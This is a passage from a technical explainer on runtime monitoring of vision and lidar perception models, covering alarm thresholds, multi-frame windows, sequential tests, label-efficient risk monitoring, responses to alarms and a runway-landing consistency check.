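*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose that ignoring a degraded image causes a loss of 50 units. If the image is actually fine, easing off the accelerator for a moment causes a loss of 1 unit, and an emergency stop causes a loss of 20. Easing off is then worthwhile when *p*, the probability that the image is degraded, is above 1/51, or 2%, and an emergency stop is worthwhile only when *p* is above 20/70, or 29%. An alarm that is true 13% of the time therefore justifies slowing down but not stopping.

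The monitor score cannot be used as *p* in this formula because it is a distance, not a probability. An engineer has to estimate *p* from the error rates and the proportion of frames that are degraded, which varies with season and location.

### Waiting for several frames

One way to reduce false alarms is to group the frames into windows of ten and raise an alarm only if the monitor flags at least five. If a clean frame has a 5% chance of a flag, independently of its neighbours, the probability of five or more flags in a clean window is

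Σ<sub>*k*=5</sub><sup>10</sup> C(10, *k*) × 0.05<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.95<sup>10−*k*</sup> = 0.006%.

C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* frames out of ten. At three windows a second, the rule raises about one false alarm every 87 minutes. It catches 97.5% of degraded windows at severity 1, while testing single frames catches 74% of degraded frames. If 1% of windows are degraded, more than 99% of alarms are true.

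Neighbouring frames are not independent, however, because they show nearly the same scene. Whatever makes the monitor flag one clean frame will probably make it flag the next. Suppose that half of the false flags come from clean scenes that the monitor flags in every frame, such as a street under a pale, featureless sky. These scenes make up 2.5% of windows, and the rule raises a false alarm in every one. The false alarm rate per window is then 2.5% instead of 0.006%, and only 28% of alarms are true.

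Misses can persist in the same way. The manifold's misses at severity 1 probably come mainly from the few types of degradation it barely detects, such as light spatter. A lightly soiled lens stays soiled, so if the monitor gives it a low score in one frame, checking nine more frames will do little to help detect it.

*TRIM*, the monitor for laser scans, gives an idea of the gain on real sequences. It combines the scans with a small network instead of counting flags, and it predicts missed objects, not degradation. The table shows the version that reads three layers of the detector. The last column gives its false alarm rate when it catches 95% of the scans with a missed object.

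| Scans used | Time covered | AUROC (%) | False alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 67.9 | 82.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 69.4 | 79.8 |
| 4 | 1.5 s | 69.2 | 82.7 |
| 6 | 2.5 s | 69.7 | 78.1 |
| 8 | 3.5 s | 69.7 | 77.4 |

Using eight scans lowers the false alarm rate by only five points, even though scans half a second apart should differ more than neighbouring video frames. Extra frames also cannot make up for a score that contains little information. When the same group averaged the detector's highest confidence score over four scans, the score's AUROC fell from 43.6% to 42.3%.

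Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, found a larger benefit from windows. They trained image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested whether monitors detected a switch to another. With a ResNet-18 classifier, scores for single images had an AUROC of 71% to 77%. Statistical tests that compared windows of 16, 32 or 64 images with a reference set generally detected the switch more often as the windows grew, and one test detected it consistently with only 16 images. Those windows contained separate photographs, which provide more independent evidence than consecutive frames. The paper reports how often the tests detected shifted windows but not how often they flagged ordinary ones, so the better detection may have come with more false alarms.

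Longer windows delay the response. At 30 frames a second, 64 frames take 2.1 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 59 metres. Ten frames take a third of a second, during which the car travels 9 metres.

Video surveillance engineers apply the same approach to the detector's own output. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), a detection in a single frame cannot raise an alarm, because fire detectors react to clouds and steam and object detectors occasionally make confident errors. Combining detections over a window of frames works best against occasional errors, and the paper reports that it sharply reduces false alarms with almost no loss of sensitivity.

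### Sequential tests

A *sequential test* updates its evidence after every frame and raises an alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough, whereas a fixed window takes equally long for weak and strong evidence. A sequential test can also limit the probability of a false alarm over the whole run. With a 5% false-alarm rate on each frame, a false alarm is almost certain within minutes.

Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, apply such a test to video. They monitor a tracker, which follows one object from frame to frame. In each frame *i*, a quality measure *M*<sub>*i*</sub> between 0 and 1 describes how well the tracker is doing, and *ε* is the lowest acceptable quality. The evidence of failure after *t* frames is

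*X*<sub>*t*</sub> = (1 + *λ*<sub>1</sub>(*ε* − *M*<sub>1</sub>)) × … × (1 + *λ*<sub>*t*</sub>(*ε* − *M*<sub>*t*</sub>)).

*X* starts at 1, grows when quality is below *ε* and shrinks when quality is above *ε*. The test raises an alarm when *X* reaches 1/*α*. If the expected quality never falls below *ε*, the probability of an alarm is at most *α*, however long the video runs.

With *α* = 0.05, the alarm level is 20. Suppose *ε* is 0.5, *λ* is 1, and the tracker jumps to the wrong car, so its quality drops to 0.2. Each frame then multiplies *X* by 1.3. Starting from 1, *X* passes 20 after 12 frames, or 0.4 seconds at 30 frames a second.

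The factor *λ* determines how strongly a frame counts and can depend only on earlier frames. One rule in the paper sets *λ* to zero while recent quality is good. Otherwise, *X* would shrink during a long period of good tracking, which would delay a later alarm.

When labels are available, the quality measure compares the tracker's box with the true one. Otherwise, it uses the tracker's internal confidence, and the guarantee covers only that confidence, so a tracker that confidently follows the wrong car will not trigger an alarm. Monroy Muñoz and colleagues tested both versions with two trackers on 50 videos from each of four collections, and report few false alarms and short delays.

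The test can still raise false alarms when neighbouring frames err together. Its guarantee holds only if the expected quality is acceptable in every frame, given the earlier frames. Suppose an engineer feeds it flags from a degradation monitor and tolerates flags on 10% of clean frames. Under the pale sky, one flag makes the next almost certain, which violates this condition. With the largest *λ* that the method allows, eight flags in a row are enough to raise an alarm, even though the images are clean.

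### Monitoring accuracy with a few labels

Other sequential tests monitor a model's error rate instead of its input. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few correct labels with many estimated ones to monitor the *running risk*, the average expected error since the start of operation. The test raises an alarm when a cautious lower estimate of the running risk exceeds a cautious upper estimate of the normal risk by more than a set tolerance.

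A second model labels the images that nobody has checked, and the method uses the checked images to correct for that model's errors. Suppose the monitored model disagrees with the second model on 20% of the unchecked images. On the checked images, it disagrees with the second model on 22% but is wrong on 30%. In its simplest version, the method adds this 8-point difference to the 20% and estimates an error rate of 28%. The correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the second model is poor, though the estimate is then less precise.

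In the main image test, a classifier labelled small photographs that slowly became noisier. At each step, the monitor received one image with a correct label and 15 without labels. The running risk crossed the limit at step 600. The new method, which also uses the unlabelled images, raised an alarm about 160 steps later. An earlier method that uses only the correct labels took about 200 steps. A label-free method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) raised no alarm during the test. The settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, and a stricter cap on false alarms would lengthen the delays.

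A delay of 160 steps means someone must label 160 more images. Labeling an image for an object detector requires drawing a box around every object, and nobody is available to do that in a moving car. The method therefore suits an operator who checks a small sample of images from a whole fleet, but it would first have to be tested on object detection.

The running average also reacts more slowly the longer a system has worked well. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the error rate jumps from its normal 10% to 30%. The running risk crosses the limit within 34 steps if the jump follows 100 good steps, but takes 334 if it follows 1,000. Zhang and colleagues accept this because they want to detect lasting deterioration. Tests such as the one in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) track the risk at each moment instead, which is more useful when a car drives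 into fog.

### Responses to an alarm

Becker and colleagues suggest taking the image again, processing it or switching to another model, but they test none of these.

Capturing another image takes one frame and can help with a brief fault, such as motion blur from a pothole, but not with fog or a dirty lens. Restoration can reduce noise or raise contrast, but it cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded. It could also lower the monitor score while a distant pedestrian is still missing from the image, so engineers should test the detector on restored images and not rely on the lower score.

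Changing the detector's confidence threshold has better support. DOBI, described earlier, chose thresholds that raised the average *F*<sub>1</sub> on degraded images, but only slightly above what a well-chosen fixed threshold achieved.

The aerial photographs give indirect evidence about switching models. On one of the new collections, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for ResNet-18, a small network, and from 98.8% to 91.5% for a larger transformer. Switching to the transformer after a correct alarm would have recovered about 7 points. The transformer was also slightly better on the familiar images, so the only reason not to use it all the time is that it needs more computation. A different sensor, such as radar, helps if the same conditions do not disable it too.

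Of the possible responses, stopping has the most clearly demonstrated drawback, which is the driving time lost in the simulated street scene. A system can lose less time by slowing down at the first sign of trouble and stopping only if the evidence keeps growing.

An aircraft can reject a single faulty measurement and continue with others. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) adapt a check that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. Their network locates known points of a runway, such as its corners, and estimates the uncertainty of each location. The software calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit these points, then calculates where the points should appear in the image. If the mismatch is too large for the estimated uncertainties, the software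 rejects the result.

Four corners provide eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation account for six unknowns, which leaves two independent checks. If one corner lands on a taxiway, no aircraft position fits all four corners, and the mismatch can reveal the error. If all four corners move together in a way that matches another possible position, the mismatch stays small and the error goes undetected. Using more points on the runway would leave fewer such errors.

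The published algorithm appears to contain a mistake. It rejects a result when the chi-square density of the mismatch is high, which with four corners would reject the best fits and accept the worst. Using the cumulative probability instead would give the intended rule, because it rises with the mismatch.

This check does not need a clean reference image, and it can expose errors that the network is confident about. It needs a known shape, so it works for a runway but not for a street with an unknown number of pedestrians.

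### Certification and warning time

According to Valentin and colleagues, vision systems for aircraft must work on a wide range of images, run in real time on board and provide *runtime assurance*, a check during the flight of whether the system is fit to use. They cite proposals from industry and regulators for handling uncertainty and for extending the ordinary avionics development process to machine learning, but say that systems meeting such requirements are still difficult to build in practice. Their check addresses one part of the problem, which is that the uncertainty the network reports can be wrong in the unusual conditions where the crew needs a warning.

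In driving, a correct alarm can still come too late, and this is one of the regulator's concerns in the Tesla investigation. A driver needs time to look up, understand the scene and take over, so a system that hands control to the driver must detect the problem well before it becomes dangerous.

*TRIM* also tested how far ahead a monitor can predict a missed object. The monitor's AUROC was 69.2% for the current scan, 69.7% for half a second ahead and 66.8% for 2.5 seconds ahead, the time a car at 100 km/h takes to cover 69 metres. The small decline is encouraging, but it may be small partly because some misses had already begun when the monitor predicted them, and a warning about those is not early.
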